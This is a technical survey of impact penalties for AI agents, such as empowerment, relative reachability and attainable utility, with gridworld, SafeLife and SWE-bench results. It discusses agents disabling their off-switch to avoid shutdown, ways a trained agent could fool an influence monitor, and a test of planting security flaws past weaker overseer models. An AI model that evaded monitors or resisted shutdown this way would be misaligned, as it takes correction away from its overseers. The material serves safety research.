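However, this penalty compares only the number of bits, not which outcomes the robot can bring about. Suppose the robot takes the sushi off the belt and puts a vase in its place, so that the vase breaks when it reaches the end. The robot has lost its options with the vase but gained options with the sushi. If it could bring about eight outcomes before and can bring about eight different ones now, it has 3 bits in both cases and incurs no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, relative reachability, therefore compares the states one by one. *Avoiding Side Effects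 By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) repeats both objections to empowerment.

### A penalty on causal action influence

Causal action influence has an advantage over empowerment here because it applies to one entity at a time, so a designer could penalise influence over the vase and leave the robot free to move the box.

In the original example, where one of ten actions breaks the vase, the robot has 0.47 bits of influence at each step beside it. Suppose the shortest path to the goal keeps the vase within reach for three steps. The penalty is then 1.41 bits for walking past the vase carefully, 0.47 bits for breaking it in the first step, and zero for taking a detour. So the penalty keeps the robot away from the vase if the detour is short. But if there is no other path, the penalty is smaller for breaking the vase than for walking past it.

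This happens because the penalty depends on the state, not the action. At any given step, the robot receives the same penalty whether or not it breaks the vase.

We could make the penalty depend on behaviour by using the robot's actual policy instead of uniformly random actions. If the robot breaks the vase with probability $p$, the mutual information is then $h(p)$, which measures how unpredictable the robot's choice is. It is zero both for a robot that never breaks the vase and for one that always does. A half-trained robot that breaks it 60% of the time would receive a penalty of 0.97 bits. Breaking it slightly less often would raise the penalty towards its maximum of 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, and breaking it more often would lower it. A training method that improves the policy in small steps would therefore teach the robot to break the vase every time, unless another part of the reward prevented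 this.

Another option is to penalise single actions by how far their predicted outcome diverges from the average outcome, a score Seitzer and colleagues use to choose actions for exploration. This penalises unusual outcomes, whether or not they are harmful. If only a few of the ten actions break the vase, breaking it gets a much higher penalty than any harmless action. But if nine of them break it, the average outcome is a 90% chance of a broken vase, so the one action that spares it gets the highest penalty.

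| Penalty in bits | One action in ten breaks the vase | Nine in ten break it |
|---|---|---|
| For breaking the vase | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| For sparing it | 0.15 | 3.32 |

Such situations are realistic. Almost any sudden movement will make a robot drop a vase it is carrying, and most ways of turning a steering wheel on a winding road take the car off the road. In these situations, where care matters most, the careful action receives the highest penalty.

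### Why a lower bound is unsafe to minimize

Even if the number of bits is the right target, penalising it is difficult because most practical estimates of influence are lower bounds, so the true value is at least as high as the estimate. A lower bound works as a reward, because if training raises it from 0.1 to 0.5 bits, the agent has at least 0.5 bits of influence. But if training against a penalty reduces the bound from 0.5 to 0.1 bits, the true value could still be 0.5 or more, because the bound may only have become less accurate.

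Causal action influence is itself a lower bound on one-step empowerment over the same entity. Suppose a robot has 1,000 actions, and exactly one of them breaks the vase. With uniformly random actions, the influence is

$$h(0.001) = 0.001 \log_2 1000 + 0.999 \log_2 \tfrac{1000}{999} = 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

The capacity is still 1 bit, because the robot could choose the breaking action half the time. If the robot can work either here or in a place where one action in ten breaks the vase, its penalty is about 40 times smaller here. Yet it can break the vase just as easily in both places if it knows which action to take.

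Estimating the influence from samples widens the gap. A sample of 64 random actions, as in Seitzer and colleagues' detection tests, misses the action that breaks the vase with probability $0.999^{64} = 0.94$. The estimate is then zero, and the robot receives no penalty for standing within reach of the vase. If the sample includes the action once, the estimate is 0.12 bits.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for every possible distribution can't exceed roughly the logarithm of the number of samples. Doubling the number of samples raises this limit by only 2 bits. A low estimate therefore can't rule out a very large influence, such as that of an agent that can write any of a vast number of messages.

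We could use an upper bound instead. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, point out that lower bounds don't suit problems where the aim is to minimize mutual information, and they propose this upper bound:

$$I_{\text{CLUB}} = \mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}\big[\log_2 p(s' \mid a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(a)}\mathbb{E}_{p(s')}\big[\log_2 p(s' \mid a)\big]$$

The first term pairs each action with the outcome it produced, and the second pairs each action with an outcome drawn at random. The bound exceeds the true mutual information by the average over outcomes of $\log_2 p(s') - \mathbb{E}_{p(a)}[\log_2 p(s' \mid a)]$. This gap is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The bound is exact only when the action has no effect on the outcome.

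The bound errs in the safe direction, but it can greatly overstate influence. For a lamp with two buttons that work 90% of the time, the bound is 1.27 bits and the true value is 0.53. If the buttons work 99% of the time, the bound is 3.25 bits and the true value is 0.92. If they always work, the bound is infinite. A robot would be penalised most for reliable control, which it often needs to do its job well.

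An upper bound on the information from uniformly random actions can also be lower than empowerment. Suppose the vase breaks 99% of the time after one action in 1,000, and 1% of the time after any other. The CLUB bound is then 0.013 bits, but empowerment is 0.92 bits. This gap comes from assuming that the robot acts uniformly at random, so better estimation can't close it.

Learning the probabilities with a neural network weakens the guarantee further. Cheng and colleagues show that the formula then gives an upper bound only under certain conditions, though it stays close to the true value if the network is accurate. They also found that the leave-one-out upper bound from Poole and colleagues is numerically unstable when minimized. Cheng and colleagues tested their own method on machine-learning problems such as adapting a classifier to new data, not on agents that choose actions.

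Using an estimate to monitor an agent is less risky than training the agent to lower it. Song and colleagues suggest monitoring as a use for their empowerment estimates, which rose when a language model typed a valid login. The signal was clearest for passwords, with valid ones scoring 0.15 bits and invalid ones −0.11, while the difference for usernames was not statistically significant. An agent that has never been trained to lower the estimate has no particular reason to find actions whose influence the estimate understates. If the estimate became a penalty, training would favor any way of gaining access that scored low. Song and colleagues also note that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over what other agents believe and decide, so an agent could keep a low score and persuade someone else to log in.

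### Choosing entities and weighing them by value

Some of the counterexamples are easy to fix. If we list each home as an entity and add up the influence over all of them, the switch that cuts the power to a million homes scores a million bits when the agent presses it half the time. If we leave the notebook off the list, the bystander no longer affects the measure. But the result now depends on which entities we list, and the switch scores 1 bit again if we list "the power grid" as one entity.

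Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose making the list so long and varied that mistakes in it hardly matter. They imagine billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The idea is that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them. Their penalty compares the probabilities of these values if the AI is switched on with the probabilities if it never is:

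$$R = \max_{w} \big| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \big|$$

$X$ is the event that the AI is switched on, and $V_w$ is the list of values in a possible world $w$. The formula measures what the AI is expected to change rather than what it could change, so breaking a vase to remove a future option no longer reduces the penalty. But it compares probabilities, not amounts of harm. A blackout in a million homes and a blackout in one bedroom both score 1 if they are certain to happen with the AI on and would not have happened otherwise.

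Measuring physical size instead of probability doesn't solve this. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will significantly shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Compared with the mass this displaces, killing every human would be a trivial change. They conclude that a measure of impact has to include what people care about.

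Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals accounts for the size of a change by using a large set of utility functions, each of which assigns a value to every possible world. The penalty is the largest change in any function's expected value that results from learning that the AI is on. If one function counts the homes with power, cutting off a million homes scores 1,000,000 and cutting off one scores 1. The notebook matters only if some function assigns it value. However, this penalty no longer measures information, and it requires functions that cover whatever people value.

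Multiplying each entity's influence by a weight would still penalise bits of influence, but it would also keep the incentive to break things. If the vase has a weight of 50, the robot's penalty for standing beside it is 50 times as large, so the robot has 50 times as much reason to break the vase. A designer who knows how much the vase matters would do better to penalise breaking it directly.

### Limits instead of penalties

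Amodei and colleagues also mention giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact, which a large task reward can't outweigh. But a limit of 1 bit of empowerment would let an agent hold the switch for a million homes while ruling out a robot that could put a cup on any of three shelves ($\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits). A limit can also be too rigid. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a robot that must always be able to restore the starting state can never make an omelette, however much somebody wants one, because it can't unbreak the eggs.

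The designer has to choose the penalty's weight. They could start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, and reduce it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this may not be safe. The designer might reduce the weight a million times without any effect, and the next reduction might take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

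In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained on a penalty with no task reward did not succeed at the task in any training run. The paper recommends penalising specific actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command, and keeping the task reward as the main training signal. Such a penalty for breaking the vase would have none of the faults described above. However, the designer would have to list the bad actions in advance, which a general penalty on influence was meant to avoid.

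### Comparing an action with doing nothing

The penalty on single actions failed because it compared each action with the average action. We could compare it with doing nothing instead:

$$D\big(P_{S'_j \mid s, a} \,\|\, P_{S'_j \mid s, \varnothing}\big)$$

where $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. Suppose the vase has a 1% chance of falling over by itself. An action that certainly breaks it then costs $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits, and an action that leaves the chance at 1% costs nothing. It no longer matters whether one action in ten breaks the vase or nine in ten do.

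But the penalty still depends on how surprising the outcome is. If the chance of the vase falling by itself is one in a million, the penalty for breaking it is 19.9 bits, though the loss is the same however likely the fall was. If the vase could never fall by itself, the penalty is infinite. Armstrong and Levinstein reject this divergence for a similar reason. The world with the AI switched on contains a fact that is impossible in the world without it, so the divergence is infinite whatever the AI does.

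Doing nothing is also hard to define. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the driver does nothing. Spilling coffee in the car then carries no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

*CAG-WAM* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind to train robots. A model predicts the future with and without a candidate action, and the action's score is the evaluation of the first future minus that of the second. The score is positive if the action makes things better and negative if it makes them worse. Mutual information can't make this distinction, because it is never negative. But the method protects the vase only if the evaluation takes it into account.

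### What researchers have tested

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent with a penalty on its own empowerment or causal action influence. The counterexamples therefore show which strategies such a penalty would reward, but not how often a trained agent would find them or how much damage it would do.

*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) describes video-game characters that researchers built to maximize their own empowerment while minimizing another agent's. The aim was to create interesting opponents, which is nearly the opposite of making an agent safe.

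*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) comes closer, but measures an agent's power by the rewards it could obtain, not in bits. One experiment, with 20-step episodes, penalised the agent for actions that raised its average score on 20 randomly generated reward functions, compared with doing nothing. The agent behaved the same way as one trained with attainable utility preservation, a related method that also penalises decreases.

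The fullest test of a penalty on power is by Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*. They define the power of agent $j$ over agent $i$ as the most that $j$ could reduce $i$'s expected reward by acting against $i$ for one step. They penalise each agent for the power its partner has over it, so the agent learns not to depend too much on its partner.

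They tested this in a cooking game for two agents, one with onions and one with tomatoes. A soup needs three of the same ingredient, and nobody can take an ingredient out of a pot. Each agent has its own pot, but a shared pot in the middle is closer. The pair can make nine soups if one agent uses the shared pot, and eight if each uses its own. But one agent can spoil the other's soup in the shared pot by adding the wrong ingredient.

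Li and Dennis compared two training methods, PRIM and SBPR. PRIM subtracts the penalty from the reward at every step. SBPR occasionally replaces the partner's action with a harmful one, so that the agent learns to protect itself. In a more dangerous version of the game, called Explosion, mixing ingredients loses 100,000 points. The table gives averages over five training runs, with power summed over each episode.

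| Game and training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Cooking, PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Cooking, SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Explosion, task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosion, PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |
| Explosion, SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |

In the cooking game, both methods reduced the task reward by about a tenth and the total power by more than half. In Explosion, PRIM reduced power by a factor of more than 1,000, but SBPR hardly changed the total. The researchers set the probability of a harmful action to 0.0001 per step, so only about one episode in a hundred contained one. Sampling missed this rare, disastrous action, as 64 random actions usually miss the one that breaks the vase.

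PRIM avoids this problem by searching for the worst action at every step. A harmful action then counts in full, even if it is one among thousands. The search was easy here because each agent had only six actions and a simulator could show what would have happened after each. With more actions, the search could miss the worst one, and this estimate of power would then also be too low.

Measuring power in points also solves the problem of the switch, because an action that could lower a score by 100,000 points counts for far more than one that could spoil a soup. But the points come from the task reward. If the kitchen contained a vase that didn't affect the reward, either agent could break it without changing the other's score, so the agent's measured power to do so would be zero.

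## Impact measures based on reachable states and attainable rewards

Li and Dennis measured power in points, but all the points came from the task, so their measure didn't protect a vase that had no bearing on it. Two other impact measures depend on what an agent could still do for purposes other than the task. Relative reachability compares the states the agent could still reach, and attainable utility preservation compares how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals.

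### Choosing a baseline

Krakovna and colleagues write such penalties in a common form:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the agent's action led to, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, and $d$ measures the deviation between them. The weight $\lambda$ should be large enough that the agent doesn't break a vase to save a few steps, but small enough that it still breaks eggs when asked to make an omelette.

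The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works if the agent causes every change. Otherwise, the measure can penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands (an example from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's 2019 paper *Conservative Agency*). In the sushi restaurant, the starting state contains an uneaten dish, so the robot has a reason to take the dish away from the customer. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

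The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. This removes the reason to take the sushi, but it creates another problem, called offsetting. Suppose a vase is on the conveyor belt and will break at the end, and the robot gets a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so once the robot has rescued it, the robot is penalized at every step for the difference. It therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

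The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The robot is penalized only once for each change, so it gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But the baseline can miss delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. When it breaks later, it would have done so even if the robot had done nothing at that step.

Turner and colleagues show how large the error can be. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the penalty measures changes in how much reward the agent could earn on one other goal, which gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on is worth 250 points, so the penalty for disabling the switch should be about that large. But an agent that does nothing at the first step could still disable the switch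 at the second, so the calculated penalty is only 1 point. The remedy is to simulate taking the action and then doing nothing for a while, and compare the result with doing nothing throughout.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes a case that this remedy doesn't fix. A robot has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on, the default outcome is a broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. The inaction baseline does give the robot a reason to close the door, because the vase stays intact if the robot never leaves the house.

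| Baseline | Compares the result with | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things were at the start | The robot takes the customer's sushi |
| Inaction | Doing nothing from the start | The robot puts the rescued vase back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | Doing nothing for one step | The robot leaves the door open |

I doubt that a baseline alone can solve this. Closing the door and putting the vase back both return the world to what it would have been without the robot. We approve of the first but not the second because we want the vase intact, and no baseline contains that information.

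### Relative reachability

One way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. This penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore look at every state, not only the baseline. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

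where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. If $\gamma = 1$, this is the probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(x; x') = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y} \max\big\{0,\; R(x'; y) - R(x; y)\big\}$$

Here $x$ is the state the agent is in, $x'$ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all $N$ possible states $y$.

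A robot starts in the top left cell of a grid with two rows of three cells and has to get to the top right cell. A vase stands between them. Walking through the vase takes two steps and breaks it, while going round by the bottom row takes four. There are 11 states, because the robot can be in any of five cells while the vase stands and any of six once it is broken. The robot can reach all 11 from the start but only 6 after it breaks the vase, so with $\gamma = 1$ the penalty for breaking the vase is $5/11 = 0.45$. The detour incurs no penalty. If the robot loses 1 point per step, it takes the detour when $\lambda$ is above 4.4.

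With $\gamma = 0.9$, ordinary movement also incurs a penalty, because it takes the robot further from some states. The penalties under the stepwise baseline total 0.41 for walking through the vase and 0.17 for the detour.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replace the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have. For each one, $Q_i(s, a)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With $\varnothing$ as doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

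$$r_{AUP}(s, a) = r(s, a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)}$$

The denominator makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this measure generalizes relative reachability, which roughly corresponds to having one auxiliary goal per state.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals on the small grid: reaching a cell next to the standing vase and reaching the bottom right corner. Let a goal $n$ steps away be worth $0.9^n$.

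| First action | Value of "next to the vase" | Value of "corner" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Walk into the vase | 0 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Step down | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

The penalties total 0.74 for the route through the vase and 0.43 for the detour. If the corner were the only auxiliary goal, the first step on each route would have a penalty of 0.11, and the penalty would not protect the vase.

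Designers may not know which goals to include, so Turner and colleagues tried random ones. Suppose a random goal gives each of the 11 states a random reward between 0 and 1, and a patient robot goes to the best state it can reach and stays there. Breaking the vase makes the best state unreachable with probability 5/11. With five such goals, there is a 95% chance that this happens for at least one of them. This helps explain why five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect in one of Turner and colleagues' experiments, though none of the functions was about side effects.

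The penalty also applies when an action *improves* the agent's ability to pursue other goals, because Turner and colleagues want the agent to accept being shut down. An agent that is off can't pursue any goal, so avoiding shutdown increases nearly all the auxiliary values. If the penalty covered only decreases, the agent could disable its off-switch without incurring it. Krakovna and colleagues reply that penalising increases also hinders desirable changes.

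### Gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues compared several versions in five small gridworlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. Most agents could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model. The method used 30 random reward functions.

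| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The same, without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| The same, penalising only decreases | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
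| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |

Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would pass all five with the same baseline and a penalty on both increases and decreases. Krakovna and colleagues found partial support for this when they trained agents for 10,000 episodes in the sushi restaurant, the vase-rescue world and a world with a box that the agent could push into a corner. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both did well in all three. The penalty for making the baseline state unreachable failed in the box world with every baseline they tried. In these small worlds, the choice of baseline mattered more than the choice between states and rewards.

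### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die by simple rules. An agent walks around a grid and gets a reward for creating or removing certain cells. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but the agent can destroy them, often just by walking past. According to the paper, both impact measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

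*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation there with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The table compares the results with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

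| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Removing cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Creating cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Creating cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

An agent penalized for every cell that differed from the starting state caused fewer side effects in some of the static tasks, but it also earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, this agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

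Turner and colleagues suspect that one auxiliary reward is enough because destroying patterns makes many goals harder at once. The choice of reward still mattered. Using a random combination of the image's pixels as the auxiliary reward cut side effects by 48% in the task with random new cells, but only slightly in the others. The results with four and eight auxiliary rewards surprised the researchers, since adding more had helped in the gridworlds. They scored the agents in the same environments used for training, usually eight at a time. In a separate test with a new environment for every episode, the method still caused fewer side effects than PPO.

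### Future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* starts from the idea that side effects matter because we may want something else done afterwards in the same place. The agent gets an extra reward for being able to complete a randomly chosen future task. Rewarding this alone would encourage interference, since a future task might need the customer's sushi. The method therefore compares the agent with an imaginary one that did nothing from the start. If the agent is $n$ steps from a future goal and the imaginary agent is $n'$ steps away, the reward for that goal in a deterministic world is

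$$\min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'})$$

The agent can't earn more by preserving an option that would have disappeared anyway. In deterministic worlds, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. The paper also gives a formal test for interference, which checks whether any behaviour earns more than doing nothing once the task reward is removed. The paper proves that no behaviour does in a deterministic world.

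In a puzzle with two coins and two boxes, agents trained without the extra reward left both boxes stuck. Agents rewarded for being able to return to the starting state did the same, because collecting a coin already made returning impossible. The future-task reward prevented both side effects. With three boxes, calculating this reward exactly took too much memory, and a neural network approximation left about one box in three stuck.

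### Turner's definition of power

Averaging over possible goals also gives a measure of how much an agent could achieve from a given state. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Turner and others, defines the power of a state as

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can expect from $s$ if its goal is $R$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a distribution over goals. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent gets whatever it does. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

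On the small grid, suppose again that every state gets a random reward between 0 and 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, power becomes the average reward of the best reachable state, which is $n/(n+1)$ for $n$ reachable states. Breaking the vase therefore lowers power from $11/12 = 0.92$ to $6/7 = 0.86$. Four-step empowerment falls from $\log_2 11 = 3.46$ bits to $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits.

Empowerment and power both grow with the number of options, but power levels off because extra options add little when most goals are already well served. When the number of reachable states rises from 10 to 1,000, empowerment triples, from 3.3 to 10 bits, while power rises by only a tenth, from 0.91 to 0.999.

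Empowerment also requires a fixed number of steps and usually counts only where the agent ends up. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, argues that empowerment can therefore misjudge control over the future. Suppose a robot will be in room A or B at noon and in room C or D in the evening. In one building it can choose freely both times, and in another, A leads only to C and B only to D. In both buildings, empowerment is 1 bit for noon and 1 bit for the evening. But if each room has a random reward between 0 and 1, the best route has an average total reward of 1.33 in the first building and 1.23 in the second.

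### Reachable, controllable and useful

Relative reachability depends on which states the agent can still reach, empowerment on how many it can reliably choose among, and attainable utility on how well it could achieve particular goals. A state can be fully reachable even when empowerment is low. On a panel whose buttons work only 54% of the time, a robot that keeps pressing will eventually get the lamp on, so that state is fully reachable with $\gamma = 1$, but the empowerment from one press is only 0.005 bits. Relative reachability also counts each lost state separately, so gains elsewhere don't cancel the loss, whereas they can under a penalty on lost empowerment.

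Turner and colleagues object that empowerment is too sensitive to how the designer encodes actions. The objection applies more strongly to causal action influence, which changes when the designer adds redundant actions. Adding redundant actions doesn't change empowerment, but splitting each movement into two half-steps does if the number of steps stays the same.

### The switch, the notebook and the vase

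The three cases that caused trouble for a penalty on empowerment are a switch for a million homes, a notebook that records every action, and a vase beside the robot.

Both measures penalize the robot for breaking the vase but not for standing beside it, so the robot has no reason to break the vase to escape a penalty.

If the agent can turn the power back on after flipping the switch, relative reachability with $\gamma = 1$ gives no penalty for the blackout, because every state is still reachable. Suppose instead that the blackout is permanent and the state records only whether the grid is on and whether a bedside lamp works. Destroying either one then makes two of the four states unreachable, so relative reachability penalizes both equally unless the state also records what people do with the power. Attainable utility penalizes destroying the grid a million times as much as breaking the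 lamp if one auxiliary reward counts the homes with power and another counts the lamp. But with random rewards over the four states, the two penalties are the same on average. Attainable utility also gives only a small penalty for a temporary blackout. If the agent can restore the power after one step, it loses one step's worth of reward, or 0.4% of the total with a discount factor of 0.996.

Relative reachability fails if the state includes what is written in the notebook. Once the robot has acted, it can never reach a state in which the first entry reads "did nothing". Every state that was reachable after doing nothing is therefore lost, whether the robot waved or broke the vase, so both actions get the same penalty. Random rewards over complete states have a similar problem. There are so many possible notebooks that some state with nearly the maximum reward is always within reach, so no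 action seems to matter much. Auxiliary rewards that ignore the notebook avoid the problem, but they give the robot no reason to leave the notebook alone.

| Case | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent blackout or broken lamp | Same penalty if each is one on-or-off variable | Different if a reward counts homes |
| Recorded actions | Same penalty for waving and for breaking the vase | Unaffected if the rewards ignore the notebook |
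| Vase within reach | Penalty only for breaking it | Penalty only for breaking it, if a reward depends on it |

### Objections and replies

Critics can object that doing nothing is a poor baseline because it may be disastrous, as when a driver lets go of the wheel. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* replies that the baseline is meant to filter out events the agent didn't cause, not to be safe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly notes that this research uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge how well the agent performs. Somebody still has to choose the baseline, and the first paper leaves that problem open.

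The penalty also depends on how the state is described. Suppose that on the small grid, the pieces of the vase lie differently depending on which of three sides the robot came from, and the state records this. There are now 23 states, and breaking the vase makes 17 of them unreachable, so the penalty rises from 0.45 to 0.74. Twelve of those 17 are only other arrangements of the broken pieces. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. They also suggest using a sample of representative states, because the exact method compares every pair. A room with 20 computers that can each be wet or dry has about a million states and a trillion pairs.

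Attainable utility preservation scales better, since it needs only one value function for each auxiliary goal, but what it protects depends on which goals are chosen. Turner and colleagues suggest using goals the agent has already learned. An agent that has learned to handle vases, clean, and make widgets would be penalized for damaging anything those tasks need. In a large world, this seems more promising than using random rewards, but it protects only what some earlier task involved.

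A deeper objection is that these methods consider only the agent's own future abilities, as Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Be Considerate*. They add the rewards that others can expect afterwards. In their example, several workers share one toolshed, and a considerate agent returns a tool it no longer needs. Two papers from November 2026 respond to the same limitation. *From Emergence to Reversibility* proposes preserving a supervisor's possible interventions in a system of many agents, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes a veto on actions that would harm whoever is in the AI's care.

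An agent that only avoids side effects may fail to help people. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, tested this in gridworlds based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child. They used a version of attainable utility preservation that penalises only decreases. In the simplest world with a trapped person, the agent left 99.7% of vats intact and rescued 0.3% of people. They then added a reward for improving the other person's situation, which the agent estimated by applying its own learned values to that person's position. With this reward, the agent rescued 99.8% of people, and it still left 99.2% of vats intact where nobody was trapped. The estimate worked partly because the agent could get trapped in a vat itself, so it would be less reliable for a harm that affects people but not robots.

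### Calibrated penalties

None of these methods solves the problem of choosing the weight $\lambda$. In SafeLife, agents stopped moving when the weight was large enough. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) presents a method that adjusts the weight while the agent is working.

They also replace the auxiliary goals with "overseers", which can be anything that gives an action a score, such as a smaller language model. With $q_i(s,a)$ as an overseer's score, $a_0$ as a cautious default action and $U$ as the agent's own rating, the system chooses the action that maximizes

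$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|$$

After each action, it observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average loss the user is willing to accept and $\eta$ is the step size. If $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.285, and each safe action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions therefore cancel one violation, a rate of one violation in 20 actions.

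Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss up to time $t$ is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight at which the agent always chooses the default. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It requires that the default never causes a loss, that every other action has a positive penalty, and that the system sees the true loss after each action. If $\bar\lambda = 3$, $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.3$, the second term is 0.11 after 100 actions and 0.011 after 1,000. In other words, the system may cause up to 11 more violations than the target allows. That might be acceptable for minor faults, but not for a disaster that can happen only once, and Overman and Bayati say that their method isn't well suited to rare catastrophes.

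Their main test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough, a medium and a minimal patch. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project. The minimal patch was the default. For comparison, the last column below gives the expected share of problems solved by choosing at random between the thorough and minimal patches, in whatever proportion gives the same rate of flaws.

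| Rule | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved | Solved by a random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always minimal | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| $\alpha = 0.01$ | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| $\alpha = 0.05$ | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| $\alpha = 0.10$ | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| $\alpha = 0.20$ | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| $\alpha = 0.25$ | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flaws stayed close to the target, but the system solved only about one to four more problems out of 300 than the random mix would. The overseers therefore seem to have added little, and most of the safety came from learning after each choice whether the patch was flawed. In practice, nobody may find out for months. Overman and Bayati prove that a bounded delay only adds to the temporary excess, but if nobody ever discovers a flaw, the weight won't rise.

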